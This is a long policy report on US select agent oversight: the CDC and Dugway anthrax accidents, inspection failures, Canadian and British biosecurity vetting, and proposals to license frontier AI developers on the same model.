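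Public health and veterinary laboratories can't easily keep the number of cleared people small. Many test for a wide range of diseases in open, shared rooms, so nearly everyone on staff could get hold of a select agent. A university can often put its Tier 1 agents in a separate room and assess only the few people who enter it, but a shared laboratory would have to assess almost its entire staff. Several such laboratories gave up Tier 1 agents or left the program instead.

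In 2015, 27 institutions withdrew their registrations, and another 16 did so in 2016. Their reasons included changing their research focus, transferring the work to another institution, and wanting to reduce administration. The published totals are not broken down by reason, and they do not separate the effect of the FBI's checks from that of the health agencies' rules.

Even a perfect record of each institution's reasons could not fully separate the health agencies' effects from the FBI's. A long FBI check burdens a lab because the CDC and APHIS require a cleared colleague to escort anyone still waiting. The agencies could reduce that burden by relaxing the escort rule, and the FBI could reduce it by finishing sooner.

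## Live anthrax from Dugway and accidents at the CDC: where inspection failed

In June 2014 the CDC, which employs most of the program's inspectors, may have exposed dozens of its own staff to live anthrax. A year later, a private company discovered that an Army laboratory was sending out live anthrax certified as dead. The shipments went back more than a decade, and inspections had not stopped them.

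### The CDC's accidents in 2014

The first accident began on June 5, 2014, when a scientist at the CDC's bioterrorism response laboratory in Atlanta prepared extracts from eight select agents, including a virulent strain of anthrax. The laboratory hoped to detect anthrax faster with a machine that identifies bacteria by their proteins. The extracts had to be dead before they left high containment, so the scientist used a chemical treatment that colleagues had tested on *Brucella*. But anthrax, unlike *Brucella*, forms spores, which are much harder to kill, as the CDC (2014) explained in its report on the incident. The laboratory had overlooked published studies that recommended filtering anthrax extracts as well.

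After the extracts had spent ten minutes in the chemicals, the scientist put some of each on growth plates to check that the treatment had worked. The colleagues had recommended waiting 48 hours for growth, but the scientist waited 24, saw none, and moved the extracts to laboratories where staff worked without respirators. The plates should then have gone into a steam sterilizer, but its door was hard to open, so they went back into the incubator. On June 13 a second scientist found anthrax growing on one of them, revealing a mistake that nobody would have discovered if the plates had been sterilized.

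In *Review of CDC Anthrax Lab Incident*, CDC director Thomas Frieden told Congress that the agency had advised 81 staff to take antibiotics and later concluded that only about half of them could have come into contact with live anthrax. Nobody fell ill. The extracts that left the laboratory had spent 24 hours in the chemicals rather than ten minutes. When the CDC later treated 50,000 spores for 24 hours, only four colonies grew.

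The CDC blamed the 2014 accident mainly on the lack of a written plan approved by senior staff. The same laboratory had sent live anthrax to two outside laboratories in 2006. It added safety checks in response, but wrote them for DNA samples, and the 2014 extracts contained protein.

APHIS investigated the CDC for two weeks. Stobbe (2014), in *Second probe details more CDC anthrax lab problems*, reported that APHIS inspectors found expired disinfectant, dangerous germs carried in Ziploc bags, and potentially exposed workers who went unexamined for five days. The CDC's own review found that staff sometimes followed colleagues through secure doors without swiping their own cards, which made it harder to tell who had been in the rooms.

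The CDC had other accidents that year. One of its influenza laboratories contaminated a mild bird flu culture with the deadly H5N1 strain, a select agent, and shipped it to a USDA laboratory. USDA scientists noticed the contamination in May and told the influenza laboratory, but Frieden did not hear of it until July. The CDC attributed the delay partly to staff who did not understand the reporting rules. Months later, the agency disclosed that Ebola material had gone from a level 4 laboratory to a level 2 laboratory.

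### What Dugway sent out

Dugway Proving Ground, an Army test site in Utah, used radiation to kill anthrax spores for other laboratories. A killed spore keeps its outer shell, so researchers can use it to develop detectors and diagnostic tests without handling the live pathogen.

On May 22, 2015, a company told the CDC that it had found live anthrax spores in a Dugway sample. Dugway had made 86 batches since 2004. It retested the 33 it still had, and 17 contained live spores. According to the U.S. Army's *AR 15-6 Investigation Report* (2015), samples from those 17 batches had reached 194 laboratories over 12 years, in all 50 states, the District of Columbia, three territories and nine foreign countries. The Government Accountability Office later put the number of shipments at 575. The real totals could be higher, because nobody could retest the other 53 batches.

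In July 2015 a Defense Department official told a House hearing that Dugway had supplied anthrax samples directly to 86 laboratories, some of which had passed samples on to 106 more. The hearing transcript, the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Continuing Concerns with the Federal Select Agent Program* (2016), also records that 31 people took preventive treatment. The samples were liquids with very few live spores, and there were no known infections.

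### Why the killing and the testing failed

Dugway used gamma radiation to kill the spores. Scientists choose the dose from a "kill curve", which shows what share of spores survives at each dose. Because a given dose kills the same share of spores in any batch, a larger batch leaves more survivors. If one spore in 100 million survives a dose, a batch of 10 million will probably have no survivors, but a batch of 100 billion will have about 1,000. The official at the House hearing agreed that all four Defense Department laboratories that killed anthrax had worked outside the range covered by experiments.

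Dugway's test for surviving spores should have caught the problem. A Pentagon review in July 2015 considered this test the key failure, according to *Poor inactivation, testing blamed for DoD anthrax errors*, published by CIDRAP, an infectious disease center at the University of Minnesota. Dugway tested only 5 percent of each sample, the smallest share of any of the four laboratories, and did so very soon after irradiation, when damaged spores may grow too slowly for anyone to notice.

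If ten live spores are scattered at random through a sample and 5 percent of it is tested, the chance of missing all ten is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 percent. With 50 live spores, it falls to about 8 percent. Sampling alone could therefore explain missing a handful of survivors but not large numbers of them, which suggests that slow growth also played a part. The Army's investigators also raised the possibility that irradiated spores repair themselves over time, which scientists had barely studied.

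Daniel Sosin of the CDC told the House hearing that Dugway's tests had found growth in several production runs and that Dugway had routinely sent them back for more radiation. He said the laboratory should have recognized that its margin of safety was too thin.

The investigations differed over how far to blame the staff. The Pentagon's review found that they appeared to have followed their own protocols but that the protocols were deficient, Inside Defense reported. The Army's harsher report, in December, described a culture of complacency dating from at least 2008 and found that some staff had manipulated or carelessly prepared "death certificates", the documents certifying that batches were dead. It named 12 people the Army should consider holding accountable, including two former commanders of Dugway. But it found no person or institution directly responsible, because the gaps in the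 science meant that even careful staff might have shipped live spores.

That conclusion may be too generous to Dugway. The other three laboratories also worked outside the experimental range, yet none of their 63 remaining batches tested positive. They made smaller quantities, which probably helped, but they also tested a larger share of each sample.

### Why inspectors did not catch it

The Army's investigators found that inspectors read procedures and checked the condition and cleanliness of the laboratory but did not review how it produced its material. Inspectors came only every two to three years. Laboratories prepared extensively for announced visits and often cut back their select agent work during them.

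According to GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017), the program held that laboratories, not inspectors, were responsible for validating their procedures. An inspector could therefore confirm that Dugway had a procedure for testing spores without finding out whether it worked.

But the government already knew that Dugway had shipped live anthrax in April 2007, when it sent a research facility spores certified as dead. Gregory Demske, a lawyer for the HHS inspector general, told the House hearing that Dugway had ignored its own test, which showed growth. In 2010 Dugway shipped more botulinum toxin than the rules allowed without authorization. Both times the inspector general sent a letter telling Dugway to examine its practices instead of imposing a fine. Demske said that fining a federal laboratory only moves money within the government and may not improve compliance. By July 2015 his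 office had imposed 20 fines on other violators, totaling $2.4 million.

The CDC could still suspend a federal laboratory's registration, and it suspended Dugway's in August 2015 after Army investigators found contamination outside the containment equipment in a Dugway laboratory. An earlier suspension, or a close review of Dugway's testing after 2007, might have prevented years of shipments of live anthrax.

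The program also had no reliable way to detect a pattern of such accidents. According to GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016), the program's reporting forms did not require laboratories to say when an accident involved material they had failed to kill. The program counted ten such incidents from 2003 through 2015, but GAO concluded the true number was unknown.

### What the FBI's checks could not prevent

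The law required FBI approval for everyone who handled live anthrax at the CDC and Dugway, and the investigations found no sign that anyone intended harm. Better background checks would not have helped, because the problems were a scientist using the wrong protocol and a 5 percent sample that was too small. Vetting reduces the risk that someone will deliberately misuse a pathogen, but it does not stop approved people from making honest mistakes. Preventing those mistakes requires sound methods, training, and inspectors who examine the work itself.

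The mistakes at Dugway also undermined the vetting, which works only if the shipping laboratory knows whether its anthrax is alive. Dead anthrax is not a select agent, so a laboratory could receive it without registering or having the FBI check its staff. Some of the people who received live spores may never have been checked. There is no published count, and many recipients were probably registered, since 181 institutions had permission to hold anthrax in 2015. But a dangerous person in an unregistered laboratory could have had live anthrax without breaking any access rule.

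### Regulators with laboratories of their own

The CDC and APHIS both run laboratories that their own program regulates, and both have tried to separate the two roles. In 2003 the CDC moved its inspectors to an office with no registered laboratories. APHIS began similar changes in 2013. Until then, its inspectors had reported to a director whose division ran laboratories they inspected.

The agencies also agreed to inspect each other. APHIS was supposed to lead inspections of CDC laboratories from 2012, and the CDC was to lead inspections of all USDA laboratories from March 2015. But GAO found that APHIS led at least three inspections of USDA laboratories later in 2015, including one at a laboratory it owned. Officials said they had overlooked the new agreement. CDC inspectors also still helped inspect CDC laboratories, because APHIS staff knew less about human pathogens.

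GAO's 2016 review provides the best evidence of unequal treatment. It found that the program had referred failures to kill pathogens at other laboratories for possible enforcement, but had not referred two at HHS laboratories in 2014. The program had no consistent written criteria for referrals, so this does not prove favoritism, but it is the sort of leniency that critics of self-regulation expect.

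Program officials defended the arrangement, saying that inspectors could ask scientists elsewhere in their agencies about unfamiliar equipment and that the CDC's emergency staff could respond quickly to a crisis such as Dugway. GAO had recommended since 2009 that a single body oversee all high-containment laboratories. At the 2015 hearing, Sosin said the CDC would not object to a single body setting rules for killing and shipping pathogens, but thought that body should be the existing program.

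An independent regulator would probably also have missed the problem at Dugway if it had read the same documents on the same schedule. Neither the CDC nor the USDA owned Dugway, so its case involved no comparable conflict of interest.

### Too few inspectors, too many vials

GAO's 2017 review also found that the inspectors were overstretched. In August 2017 APHIS had 11 inspector positions and the CDC had 51, seven of them vacant. APHIS inspectors generally spent 50 to 75 percent of their time traveling, while the CDC capped its inspectors' travel at 40 percent. In 2016 the CDC took up to 224 business days to issue an inspection report, and 27 percent of its reports missed the 30-day target. One laboratory lost a grant because the program took more than a year to approve a change to its registration.

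Most inspectors had advanced degrees, and most of the laboratories GAO interviewed thought them competent. But the inspectors applied the rules inconsistently and had trouble keeping up with new techniques. Some APHIS inspectors said they lacked the knowledge for parts of the job, and APHIS had assigned a security specialist to inspect ventilation systems. Inspectors rarely attended outside conferences, partly because their agencies gave scientists presenting research priority for travel money.

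GAO's experts also thought inspectors were looking for the wrong things. Inspectors spent long hours counting vials and checking records, down to whether "Rob" in one document was the registered "Robert" in another. Yet laboratories had reported no thefts since 2003, and the serious incidents of 2014 and 2015 were all safety failures.

APHIS officials replied that Congress had created the program to prevent terrorism and that it should not drift too far from security. They also pointed out that an inspector can easily see whether a door has a lock, but not whether people work safely when nobody is watching. Both points are fair, but the second suggests that inspectors concentrated on what was easy to check. The lack of thefts is also weaker evidence than it looks, because good security may have prevented some and others may have gone unnoticed.

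### What the agencies changed

After the 2014 accident, the CDC closed its bioterrorism laboratory to select agent work, temporarily stopped all transfers of biological material out of its high-containment laboratories, and promised to make one official responsible for laboratory safety. The Federal Select Agent Program has required laboratories since 2017 to test the methods they use to kill pathogens. It now also classes failure to follow a validated method as a serious violation and refers every suspension to an outside agency for investigation.

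GAO made 11 recommendations in 2017, and GAO has since closed all of them as implemented:

| Problem in 2017 | What the agencies did |
|---|---|
| APHIS had inspected USDA laboratories despite the agreement | APHIS now leads inspections of CDC laboratories, and the CDC leads those of APHIS laboratories |
| Nobody had assessed the risks of self-regulation | An outside review in 2019 made eight recommendations, and the program planned regular assessments by an independent board |
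| Inspections did not target the greatest risks | The program scores laboratories on their size, agents and past violations |
| Training had gaps | The agencies created 12 joint courses for new inspectors and six for experienced ones |
| Laboratories learned little from each other's mistakes | The program agreed to share common violations, equipment failures and good practices |

Some of these changes are narrower than they look. The 2015 agreement gave the CDC the lead in inspecting every USDA laboratory, but the current one covers only laboratories that APHIS owns, so APHIS can again lead inspections at other USDA laboratories. GAO asked the program to identify the most dangerous laboratory activities, but the new scores rank whole laboratories. A high score can lead to more frequent inspections, but inspectors cannot tell from it which procedure to examine. None of the 11 recommendations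 required the CDC or APHIS to stop regulating its own laboratories.

In February 2017 the program decided to stop announcing the inspections it carries out between renewals. This addresses the Army's complaint more directly, since laboratories cannot prepare for unannounced visits or quietly pause their work before them.

### Whether oversight has improved

The program reportedly suspended or revoked ten registrations from 2003 to 2016, but none in 2024. Laboratories may have become safer, inspectors may have become more lenient, or the difference may be chance. Ten in 14 years is about 0.7 a year, and if suspensions and revocations occurred at random at that rate, about half of all years would have none.

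None of the releases reported in 2024 made anyone ill, so that year's accidents did little damage to health. This doesn't show that laboratories had their pathogens under control, since Dugway shipped live anthrax for over a decade without a known infection. A year without illness is also better evidence about ordinary spills and exposures, which are frequent, than about rare accidents with a pathogen that spreads easily between people.

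Laboratories now receive inspection reports sooner. CDC inspectors missed the 30-day target for 36 percent of reports in 2015 and 27 percent in 2016. The Federal Select Agent Program, counting both agencies, missed it for 12 percent in 2025 and took 19 days on average. Without that autumn's 43-day funding lapse, about 99 percent would have been on time. Faster reports let laboratories fix problems sooner, but they would not have helped at Dugway, where inspectors had not found the problem.

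The program does not regulate laboratory equipment. In 2026 GAO reported that HHS and the USDA had sold 1,316 used pieces from 2022 through 2025 without assessing whether buyers could use them to make weapons. According to CIDRAP's *Feds sold lab equipment that exposed US to ‘severe bioterrorism threat’*, nine of the items were freeze dryers and mass spectrometers subject to export controls, and the departments had not flagged them as federal rules require. GAO investigators used false identities, including that of a nonprofit, to obtain four pieces that experts considered a biosecurity risk. The departments had concentrated on decontaminating the equipment and paid little attention to who was buying it. GAO made four new recommendations, including regular risk assessments by both departments, and the agencies generally agreed and said they planned to act.

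## Canada and Britain: other ways to divide the work and define what is regulated

In the United States, the CDC and APHIS judge both the safety and the security of a laboratory, while the FBI searches records. Canada's public health agency licenses and inspects laboratories and decides who may enter the most sensitive areas, using information from the police and the intelligence service. In Britain, the workplace safety regulator handles safety, while the police and the Home Office, the interior ministry, handle security.

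### Canada's licences

Canada's *Human Pathogens and Toxins Act* (2009) prohibits anyone from knowingly possessing, using, producing, storing or transferring a human pathogen without a licence. The Minister of Health may issue a licence only if the work poses no undue risk to public health, safety or security. In practice, the Public Health Agency of Canada (PHAC) administers and enforces the Act, which took full effect in December 2015.

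The Act sorts pathogens into risk groups. Risk Group 2 pathogens can cause serious disease but seldom do. Risk Group 3 pathogens are likely to cause serious disease, but they do not spread easily and doctors can usually treat the disease. Risk Group 4 pathogens are likely to cause serious disease, spread readily and usually have no effective treatment. A licence lasts up to five years for Risk Group 2, three years for most Risk Group 3 pathogens and one year for Risk Group 4. An American registration can last three years for any agent.

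Each laboratory must have a biological safety officer, whose job resembles that of an American Responsible Official. The officer checks licence applications, deals with PHAC, arranges training and carries out internal inspections. Since March 2026, officers have had to live in Canada, and licensed organizations have had to be formed there.

Canada licenses much more ordinary work than the American program but vets far fewer people. The Public Health Agency of Canada's *PHAC Biosecurity Program Annual Report 2018–2019* reports 986 licences in March 2019, 916 of them for Risk Group 2 and two for Risk Group 4. It also reports that 439 people held security clearances. The American program had 230 registered entities and 8,902 approved people at the end of 2024. The comparison is rough because the years differ and one Canadian organization may hold several licences.

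### How Canada vets people

Canada requires a clearance only for people who enter areas containing "security sensitive biological agents". It takes these from a list kept by the Australia Group, an association of governments that coordinates export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons. They are the listed human pathogens in Risk Groups 3 and 4, apart from a few such as rabies virus, and the listed toxins above a minimum quantity.

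Applicants give PHAC their addresses, employers and colleges for the past five years, and details of any spouse or partner. Their fingerprints go to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, according to the Government of Canada's *Biosecurity* page. The laboratory must confirm that the applicant needs access. Foreigners must also submit a résumé and, where local authorities provide them, police records from everywhere they have lived in the past five years.

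Under the Government of Canada's *Human Pathogens and Toxins Regulations* (2015), the Minister must then run four checks:

- a criminal record check
- a search of relevant police files, including intelligence
- a security assessment by the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS)
- a credit check

BRAG does not check applicants' credit, and the Canadian regulations do not specify how a bad credit record affects the decision. The Minister must consider, among other factors, whether someone could induce the applicant to do something dangerous, and heavy debts might make that easier.

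Canada has no list of automatic bars like the American one. The Minister must consider how serious an offence was, how long ago it happened and what sentence followed. A scientist with an old conviction can obtain a clearance in Canada, whereas an American with a felony conviction cannot unless the record is expunged. A Canadian with no convictions can also be refused, for example because of an association with a member of a terrorist group. The Minister may postpone an application while a relevant criminal charge is pending. In the United States, an indictment for a serious crime bars the person at once.

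The Canadian approach is fairer to people with minor or old offences, and it resembles the National Research Council's 2009 proposal for American appeals. It is also less predictable, because applicants have to wait for the Minister's judgment, while an American can read the statute to find out whether a conviction disqualifies them. PHAC must also interpret intelligence about people, which is unusual for a health agency.

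Canada's four checks probably would not have stopped Bruce Ivins. He had no convictions, and none of the checks routinely covers psychiatric records or involves interviews with people who know the applicant. The Minister can ask an applicant for more information, but would need a reason to do so.

A clearance lasts up to five years and remains valid when its holder moves to another laboratory. If a laboratory bars a clearance holder, it must tell the Minister why, and the Minister may suspend the clearance. One laboratory's concerns can therefore affect the person's access everywhere in Canada.

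People without clearance may enter if a cleared person escorts them. The escort may take only one visitor at a time, and must stay in the same room and watch them constantly. People whose clearance the Minister has refused, suspended or revoked may not enter even with an escort.

Someone who is refused a clearance or loses one has 30 days to ask the Minister to reconsider. The Act gives laboratories a stronger form of review. If the Minister suspends or revokes a licence, the laboratory can have three experts examine the decision. The Minister chooses one, the laboratory chooses another, and those two choose the chair. The Minister must consider their findings but makes the final decision.

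### Protection for people who report a loss

Canada also gives some legal protection to people who report a missing pathogen, as Thomas Butler did. A Canadian laboratory must tell the Minister without delay if a pathogen is missing, but prosecutors generally cannot use that report against the laboratory or its staff in a criminal case. This protection does not apply to people who lie or show reckless disregard for others' safety.

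A similar rule would have helped Butler only partly. It would probably have covered his first report to the university that his vials were missing, but it might not have covered his later statements to the FBI. Prosecutors also had other evidence about his parcel to Tanzania and his research contracts. Still, a researcher who finds a vial missing has less reason to keep quiet if the report cannot be used as evidence.

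The Canadian government evidently thinks laboratories still report too little. Parliament amended the Act in March 2026, partly to lower the threshold for reporting dangerous incidents, according to the Public Health Agency of Canada's *Government of Canada strengthens oversight and security* (2026). Some amendments will not take effect until the government writes new regulations.

### Britain's safety regulator

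The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulates workplace safety in Britain, including in laboratories. For most human pathogens, a laboratory's main duty is to notify HSE. According to HSE's *CBA1* guidance, the laboratory must do so at least 20 days before first using agents from Hazard Groups 2, 3 or 4 at a site. HSE can ask for more information during that time. Laboratories must also notify HSE when they start using certain other listed agents or send a Hazard Group 4 agent to another site.

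Some animal pathogens require a licence. HSE issues it, inspects the laboratory and enforces the rules, as the University of Glasgow explains to its staff. The university also warns that two sets of safety rules can apply to the same work, and that staff must then follow the stricter one.

### Britain's police and Home Office

Soon after the anthrax letters, Parliament created separate security rules in the *Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001*. Anyone who plans to keep or use a listed pathogen or toxin must first notify the Home Office. Police can then demand information about security, enter the premises on two working days' notice, question the people in charge and order better protection. If the laboratory has not taken adequate measures and seems unlikely to, the Home Secretary can order it to dispose of the material.

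Police can also require a list of everyone who has access, with each person's name, date of birth, address and nationality. After that, the laboratory may admit only the people on the list. To add someone, it must submit a supplementary list and wait 30 days, unless the chief officer of police allows access sooner.

Only the Home Secretary can bar a person, and does so by signing a direction to the laboratory. The Home Secretary must believe this is necessary for national security, a narrower test than Canada's "undue risk".

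If nobody intervenes within the 30 days, the newcomer may start work. In the American and Canadian systems, by contrast, a person stays out, or under escort, until the government approves them. If Britain had a backlog like BRAG's in 2003, the laboratory could keep working, but people would gain access after 30 days even if the authorities had not finished checking them.

Britain also sends appeals outside the ministry. A person barred by the Home Secretary can appeal to the Pathogens Access Appeal Commission, which must allow the appeal if the decision was flawed under the principles of judicial review. Those principles concern whether a decision was lawful, rational and fair, so the commission cannot overturn it merely because its members would have decided differently. A laboratory that considers a security order unreasonable can appeal to a magistrates' court. Anyone who ignores an order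 without a reasonable excuse can be imprisoned for up to five years.

| Task | United States | Canada | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| License or register laboratories | CDC or APHIS | Minister of Health, through PHAC | HSE receives safety notices and licenses some animal pathogens; the Home Office receives security notices |
| Inspect them | CDC and APHIS | PHAC | HSE for safety, police for security |
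| Vet staff | FBI, plus the employer for Tier 1 agents | PHAC, with police and CSIS information | Police receive the names |
| Decide on a person's access | CDC or APHIS, which must refuse a restricted person | Minister of Health | Home Secretary, but access goes ahead unless the Home Secretary bars it |

The British division gives the police a routine role inside laboratories, which the FBI does not have. It also lets safety inspectors concentrate on safety. American inspectors have to cover both safety and security, and at Dugway they missed the safety problem. Having two regulators creates extra work for laboratories. The University of York handles this by making its health and safety department the main contact for both the Home Office and the local police counter-terrorism officer.

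### What the American list covers

The American program regulates what is on its list, which makes the rules easy to apply. A scientist can look up whether an organism needs registration, an inspector can check the freezer for it, and a prosecutor can prove that someone had it.

*Catching bugs* (Anderson-Samways and Acharya, 2023) examines the program for lessons about regulating AI, where dangerous capabilities may also be hard to list in advance. The report was written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organization, and draws partly on interviews with three former CDC officials. It finds that standard lists and checklists work well for hazards that experts already understand and know how to contain. Inspectors also need less technical expertise to apply them.

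The weakness of a list is that it covers only dangers someone has already identified. A modified select agent generally stays under the rules, but if a scientist makes an unlisted virus more deadly or more contagious, the program may have no authority over the result. The laboratory would then not have to register for that work, and the FBI would not check the staff.

HHS can list engineered pathogens, and in 2021 it added viruses that combine parts of the SARS virus with the virus that causes COVID-19. But it can't list a pathogen that nobody has described yet. Anderson-Samways and Acharya consider this the program's most serious gap, because they think engineered pathogens carry the greatest risk of a global catastrophe.

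### Restricted experiments

One American rule does depend on what scientists plan to do with an agent. Laboratories need special approval for "restricted experiments", which include making a select agent resistant to drugs in ways that could make the disease harder to control. Scientists who are unsure whether an experiment is restricted can ask the program.

From 2014 to 2021 the program received 113 requests. It found that 20 met the definition of a restricted experiment, and it denied eight, an average of one a year. Anderson-Samways and Acharya put the number of experiments prevented by late 2021 at about ten, which may be rounded or include earlier years.

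Eight experiments that laboratories wanted to do did not get approval, which is some evidence that the rule has an effect. The numbers do not measure how dangerous those experiments would have been, and they leave out any that scientists abandoned without asking for approval. The 93 requests that fell outside the definition could mean that laboratories were cautious, that the definition is narrow, or both.

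The rule mainly covers work with agents and toxins already on the list. It does not require approval for an experiment that makes an unlisted virus more contagious.

### Canada's duty to assess risk beyond its list

Canada also publishes a registry of pathogens, but the Act's definition of a human pathogen includes any unlisted microorganism, nucleic acid or protein that belongs in Risk Groups 2 to 4, including synthetic forms. Working with a newly engineered virus in one of those groups therefore requires a licence as soon as the virus exists.

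Suppose a researcher alters a harmless virus so that it is likely to cause serious disease in people. That is enough to put it in Risk Group 3 or 4 in Canada, but in the United States it becomes a select agent only if it fits an entry on the list. A researcher in Canada who made such a virus by accident, without a licence for it, would have to tell the Minister without delay and then dispose of it or transfer it to a licensed laboratory.

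Someone in the laboratory therefore has to assess the risk. A laboratory must have a plan for managing biosafety and biosecurity risks before the Minister licenses it for research. The regulations then require scientists to give written notice whenever they intend to make a pathogen more harmful, more contagious or more resistant to treatment, or a toxin more poisonous.

That notice goes to the licence holder and the biological safety officer, not to the government, so PHAC may not know about a risky experiment in advance unless the result would fall outside what the licence allows. The American rule on restricted experiments is stricter on this point but covers far fewer experiments. By contrast, a Canadian laboratory must tell the Minister without delay when it has made a pathogen less dangerous.

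In March 2026, the Public Health Agency of Canada (PHAC) gave Canadian scientists more help with these judgments by publishing a guideline on research with "dual-use potential", meaning research that people could misuse. The guideline covers how to identify, assess and reduce the risk of misuse in work with pathogens, toxins or other biological material (PHAC, *Publication of the Risk Management for Dual-Use Potential in Life Science Research*, 2026).

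Canada's security clearances still depend on the Australia Group's list, which changes only when the group's members agree. A new virus can require a licence without being on that list, in which case the people who handle it do not need clearances. In an emergency, the Minister can add a dangerous new pathogen by interim order, according to a separate Government of Canada page, but someone must first recognize the emergency.

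A broad definition is also harder to enforce. Scientists can disagree about a new organism's risk group, and a prosecutor would have to prove that the accused knew what they were working with. Canadian law reflects the value of a clear list. For a pathogen in the registry, a court can convict someone only if the registry was reasonably accessible to them and gave the pathogen's risk group.

Britain combines the two approaches. Its safety law requires laboratories to assess the risks of all contained work with genetically modified organisms and to notify HSE before they first use a site for it, according to HSE's *GMOs and the law*. Its security law covers listed organisms and genetically modified versions of them that can still cause serious harm. A laboratory that engineered a dangerous virus from an unlisted one would therefore have to comply with the safety law, but might not have to notify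 the Home Office.

### Unregistered laboratories

Most laboratories that never register with the American program are breaking no rules, because they hold no listed agents, but some may still do dangerous work. The United States has had other policies on risky research and on genetic engineering, but Anderson-Samways and Acharya note that these apply only to institutions with federal funding. A company that uses its own money to modify an unlisted virus can fall outside both those policies and the select agent rules.

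Canada closes this gap by requiring a licence no matter who pays for the work. Before transferring a pathogen, a scientist must also take reasonable care to confirm that the recipient has a suitable licence or is exempt. This makes it harder for an unlicensed laboratory to obtain even Risk Group 2 cultures from a licensed one. The American program requires authorization only for transfers of select agents.

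None of the three systems can reliably find a laboratory that hides. All of them depend on the people who hold pathogens to come forward, and their inspectors normally visit places they already know about. British police can apply for a warrant to search for and seize a listed pathogen if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that someone is keeping it without notifying the Home Office. But they first need a reason to suspect that site, such as a tip like the one that led the FBI to Tomas Foral.

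### Why earlier American proposals stalled

Reformers proposed a more risk-based American program in 2010 and again in 2015, and some wanted it to cover engineered pathogens. The government adopted parts of the idea, such as the Tier 1 category and, later, risk scores for registered laboratories, but neither extends the program to anything it didn't already cover.

Nobody has clearly explained in public why the broader proposals failed. Anderson-Samways and Acharya looked for a reason and called it "very unclear". They suggest that CDC inspectors may have lacked the expertise to assess risks case by case, or that the CDC may have feared liability if it approved something that later caused harm.

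The first suggestion fits GAO's 2017 findings about the inspectors. With a list, inspectors can ask whether a laboratory has a particular organism, while a risk-based system would require them to judge what an experiment might produce. The second suggestion is plausible, but there is little evidence for it.

Experts often disagree about how dangerous a pathogen that does not yet exist would be, so a regulator would struggle to defend refusing an experiment because of the pathogen's predicted danger. The American statute also builds the program around a list, so HHS probably could not make laboratories register for unlisted pathogens without new legislation.

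### The federal research policy of July 2026

In July 2026 the Trump administration announced a policy that covers certain experiments whether or not the pathogen is a select agent. It ends federal support for "dangerous gain-of-function" research and tightens oversight of some research with foreign partners, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Gain-of-function research alters a pathogen or toxin in ways that make it more harmful, more contagious or able to infect new species, often to learn how it might evolve or to design vaccines. Agencies were due to implement the policy in mid-November.

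Scientists must keep checking whether their own projects fall under the policy. A new government board will review proposals that may involve dangerous gain-of-function research and advise the agencies that would fund them. The policy does not ban the development of essential medical products.

ASM, the professional society for microbiologists, objected that the policy defines the affected research too broadly and would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, said the government should spend money on safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting the work. The administration holds that some experiments are too dangerous to ever do, however good the facilities.

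The policy deals with the main weakness of the select agent list, but only for research the government funds. Private laboratories can continue for now, and a working group will consider whether to regulate privately funded research or ask for legislation. Canada, by contrast, allows most such research but requires a licence from everyone who does it.

### A proposal for a single agency

The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (June 2026) argues that more rules of this kind will not be enough. Its author, Sam Weiss Evans, writes that the government usually waits for something to go wrong, picks the nearest available solution and gives the job to whichever agency is convenient. Responsibility for biosecurity is now scattered across dozens of agencies. Evans also argues that each part of the system recognizes only the problems its existing tools can address.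 The select agent list is an example, because the program largely misses pathogens that are not on it.

Evans wants one federal agency whose main job is to prevent biological threats. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, whose 11 members included four sitting members of Congress, unanimously recommended a similar consolidation in 2025. A bill in Congress, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026, would take a first step. Section 6 would require the White House to identify gaps in oversight, look for functions to combine and write a plan, but it would not create an agency.

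The government has spent about two decades on basic oversight of companies that make DNA to order. Evans thinks a single agency could have introduced screening of orders in 18 months and tested a no-fault system for reporting suspicious ones within two years. These figures come from a thought experiment, so they are weak evidence that a new agency would be faster.

PHAC already holds most of the powers that Evans wants to bring together, yet according to the Public Health Agency of Canada's *New Amendments to the Human Pathogens and Toxins Act* (2026), the 2026 amendments were the first major update to the Canadian law since 2015. The amended law, however, lets the Minister update the pathogen registry directly or delegate that task to PHAC staff. In Britain, both Houses of Parliament must approve a change to the security list. How quickly a country can respond to a new pathogen therefore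 depends on who may change the rules as well as on how many agencies share the work.

A single American agency with no laboratories of its own would have one clear advantage, because the CDC and APHIS would no longer regulate themselves. The FBI could keep doing its checks. In Canada, PHAC decides who gets a clearance but relies on the police and CSIS for much of what it knows about an applicant.

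## Proposals to license AI developers on the select agent model

A laboratory needs the select agent program's permission before it may keep anthrax, whereas most licensing applies to a finished product. A drug company, for example, can study a compound for years before it needs permission to sell it. The program's early permission requirement appealed to people who wanted to regulate frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, before their models reach the public.

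### The 2023 case for licensing development

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023) drew the comparison. Its 24 authors, not all of whom endorsed every claim, included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They were worried about models that could substantially help someone cause mass harm, such as by building a biological weapon or mounting a major cyberattack.

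One proposal described two points at which the government could require a license. A deployment license would resemble drug approval: the developer would have to show that it had met safety standards before releasing a model widely. A development license would apply earlier. To get one, a developer might have to protect its models from theft, keep a register of safety incidents, and assess the risks before each new training run.

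The main argument for the earlier license is that a model can do harm before its release. Someone can steal or leak it. Developers also use new models internally and try them out on small groups, so no clear line separates research from deployment. Some companies may never release a model and may use it only to develop other products. A regulator that oversees training would also learn sooner what the technology can do.

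Few industries need a license for research, but Anderljung and colleagues gave two American examples of such requirements: experimental aircraft need a special certificate before they are tested, and laboratories must register with the select agent program. The paper described the program in a single sentence, which blurred the division of labor by listing the FBI's security risk assessments among registrants' duties. It took no position on which agency should regulate AI.

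The analogy is imperfect because an AI developer, unlike a scientist who orders anthrax, may not know whether a model is dangerous until it has been trained. A development license therefore needs some way to predict danger before training. Anderljung and colleagues suggested starting with the computing power used in training, but warned that better data or algorithms can produce an equally capable model with less. They also thought that licensing was justified only for the riskiest work and might be too burdensome for the risks posed by the models of 2023.

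### What the first close study concluded

Five months later, Anderson-Samways and Acharya examined the program itself for lessons. They read the literature and interviewed three former CDC officials who had worked as inspectors. One of them had since become a senior official at a high-containment laboratory. Two of the three reviewed the report for accuracy.

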